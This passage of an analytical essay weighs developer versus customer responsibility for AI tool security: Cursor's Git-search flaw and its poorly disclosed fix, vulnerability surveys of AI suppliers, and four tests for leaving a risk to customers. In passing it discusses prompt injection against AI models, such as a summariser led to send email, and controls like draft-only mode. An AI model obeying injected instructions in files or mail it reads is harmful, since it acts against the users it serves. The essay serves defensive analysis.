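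Mindgard has the better argument. The flaw was in how Cursor searched for a program, and other tools, including Git LFS and GitPython, had already fixed similar flaws. The standard remedy is to run Git only from a trusted location, which barely inconveniences users. Needing a precise file name wasn't much of an obstacle, because the attacker chooses the name. Cursor's defence would be reasonable for prompt injection, where the developer can't make the model safe against every hostile file and the customer can choose what it reads.

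The defence also has a problem regardless of who should have fixed the flaw, because customers can't manage a risk they don't know about. For seven months, Cursor treated the risk as theirs to manage without having told them about this particular danger.

Cursor then fixed the flaw, but customers had trouble finding this out. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a post on Cursor's forum, one customer wrote that its security team had suspended use of the editor. Press reports quoted a spokesperson as saying that Cursor had addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published, but the customer could find no advisory or fixed version number to show the team. In the customer's own tests, the malicious file no longer appeared to run, yet Cursor's statement still presented Workspace Trust as the solution.

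The public vulnerability record couldn't settle the matter. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and links to Mindgard's account and an advisory by the security company VulnCheck, but not to any advisory from Cursor. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) names only version 3.2.16, so companies with other versions couldn't tell from it whether they were safe. In August, Cursor updated its statement to recommend version 3.13.25 or later. It also confirmed to the customer that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and promised to communicate such issues better.

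A developer may fix a flaw quickly without clearly notifying customers. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor fixed another flaw of this kind within three days and then closed the bug report as informative. If a company publishes advisories only for reports that its bounty programme accepts, customers may never hear about such a fix.

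Cursor responded differently when an attacker got into its own systems that autumn. The attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to the company Fireworks, and a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace. *An update on our recent security incident* reports that Cursor contacted each affected customer directly. Cursor acknowledged that the incident involved its own data, credentials and systems. The faulty search for Git was equally Cursor's own work, although it ran on customers' computers.

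### How well suppliers secure their own systems

A supplier must secure its own servers, because customers can't install patches there. Black Kite (2026), a company that rates the security of other companies' suppliers, published a survey on 10 November suggesting that many AI suppliers fall short. Black Kite found at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies.

That figure probably overstates the number of companies an attacker could break into. According to *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), Black Kite scanned the companies from outside, determined which software versions they ran and compared these with lists of known flaws. It didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws, and its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, called each finding "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". An outside scan may also miss a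 supplier's repair if the version number stays the same.

Black Kite did check one flaw more closely. Rapid Reset lets an attacker knock a web service offline, but only if the service has a feature called HTTP/2 switched on. Version numbers had flagged 2,902 companies:

| Result of the closer check | Companies |
|---|---|
| Exposed | 963 |
| Feature switched off on every system checked | 1,059 |
| Impossible to verify from outside | 880 |

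Of the 2,022 companies that Black Kite could check, about 48% were exposed. That rate doesn't justify halving the 34.2%, because Rapid Reset depends on an optional feature, which many other flaws don't, and a company with several flagged flaws belongs in the total if even one is real.

More worryingly, Black Kite found that 9.8% of the companies had flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, there or elsewhere. Excluding Rapid Reset, a flaw that can interrupt a service but doesn't expose data, the share is 5.5%, or 1,001 companies.

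Black Kite has a commercial interest in these results. It sells security ratings based on such scans, some insurers use its data to decide which companies to cover, and its report recommends the kind of continuous monitoring it sells. This is a reason to rely more on the confirmed figures than on the headline. However, Hinton could report the method's limits in such detail partly because Black Kite disclosed them.

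The survey also covers only ordinary software, so it doesn't measure how well any model resists prompt injection. Nearly half of the companies with a known headcount have ten or fewer employees. A customer that relies on a supplier that small to watch for attacks should ask who does that work. Many suppliers also make it hard for outsiders to report flaws. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors they studied.

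Customers don't seem to do better. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) takes its title from a report by Orca, a cloud security vendor. According to Orca, 81.2% of companies that run AI software packages have at least one known vulnerability in them. The 99.9% is a share of alerts, so one company with thousands of alerts could count thousands of times. If alerts disappear once a customer installs the fix, nearly all the remaining ones will be unpatched. The 81.2% is more useful, and it is high enough that a developer shouldn't rely on customers to patch what it could have secured itself.

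### Four tests for leaving a risk to the customer

A developer can fairly leave a risk to the customer if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Has the developer reduced the risk as far as it can?
2. Has it disclosed the remaining risk in terms that the customer can measure?
3. Has it offered a control that works in normal use?
4. Can the customer decline the feature and keep the rest of the product?

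"As far as it can" needs an outside standard, because the developer would otherwise judge its own effort. If similar products have already removed the weakness easily, as with Cursor's search for Git, the developer hasn't done enough. If nobody can remove the weakness, customers can compare the product's attack success rate with those of similar products, and the developer can publish what it tried and why it stopped. An unavoidable risk may become avoidable within months if a better training method or filter becomes available.

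The amount of work involved matters as well. Suppose a developer could fix a flaw in 200 hours, or tell 10,000 customers to spend two hours each on a workaround. The workaround would take 20,000 hours if every customer applied it, and many never would. The developer may still prefer to send the notice, since it doesn't pay for the customers' time.

Disclosure has to be precise enough to change a customer's decision. Larkfield's revised attack success rates did this by giving customers a reason to switch the assistant back to drafts.

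A control isn't workable if using it means giving up what the customer bought. For example, Workspace Trust's restricted mode protected a coding agent by disabling it. Draft-only email is a better control, because the assistant still writes the email and a person only has to press "send". A control should also be available in every edition at no extra cost, since customers on the cheapest plan face the same attacks.

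The option to decline a risky function is most meaningful when the function is off by default. An administrator who turns on automatic sending after reading the attack success rate has made a choice and should bear some responsibility for it. If the function is already on, an administrator may leave it on only because they couldn't find the switch, which isn't a choice. If the only way to decline is to cancel the whole product, a large company may be able to do so, but a small one that keeps all its records in it probably can't.

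The tests give different results for the cases already discussed:

| Risk | Reduced as far as possible? | Disclosed measurably? | Workable control? | Can the customer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's search for Git, before the fix | No, a standard remedy existed | No | No, the setting disabled the AI features | No, opening a folder was enough |
| Prompt injection in the invented Larkfield Summariser | Probably, if Larkfield keeps improving its model and filter | Yes | Yes, draft-only email | Yes, for email |
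| An unpatched server at a supplier | No | Rarely | No | Only by leaving the supplier |
| A free model whose page warns only of "possible misuse" | Unknown | No | No | Yes, by choosing another model |

The free model is the hardest of these to judge. A volunteer who gives a model away can't reasonably owe its users what a large company owes paying customers, and strict duties might lead volunteers to stop publishing. But testing a model against one common attack and stating the result takes much less work than preventing the attack. A volunteer who can't do even that could write "not tested for prompt injection", which gives an operator more information than a vague warning does.

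An operator can also accept a risk that mostly falls on other people. When a law firm lets an assistant read its correspondence, an attack may expose clients who never agreed to the assistant's use and can't turn it off. The firm's consent is therefore a weaker reason for the developer to leave the risk unaddressed. The developer should set stricter defaults than the firm might choose for itself, and the firm should ask its clients before loosening those defaults.
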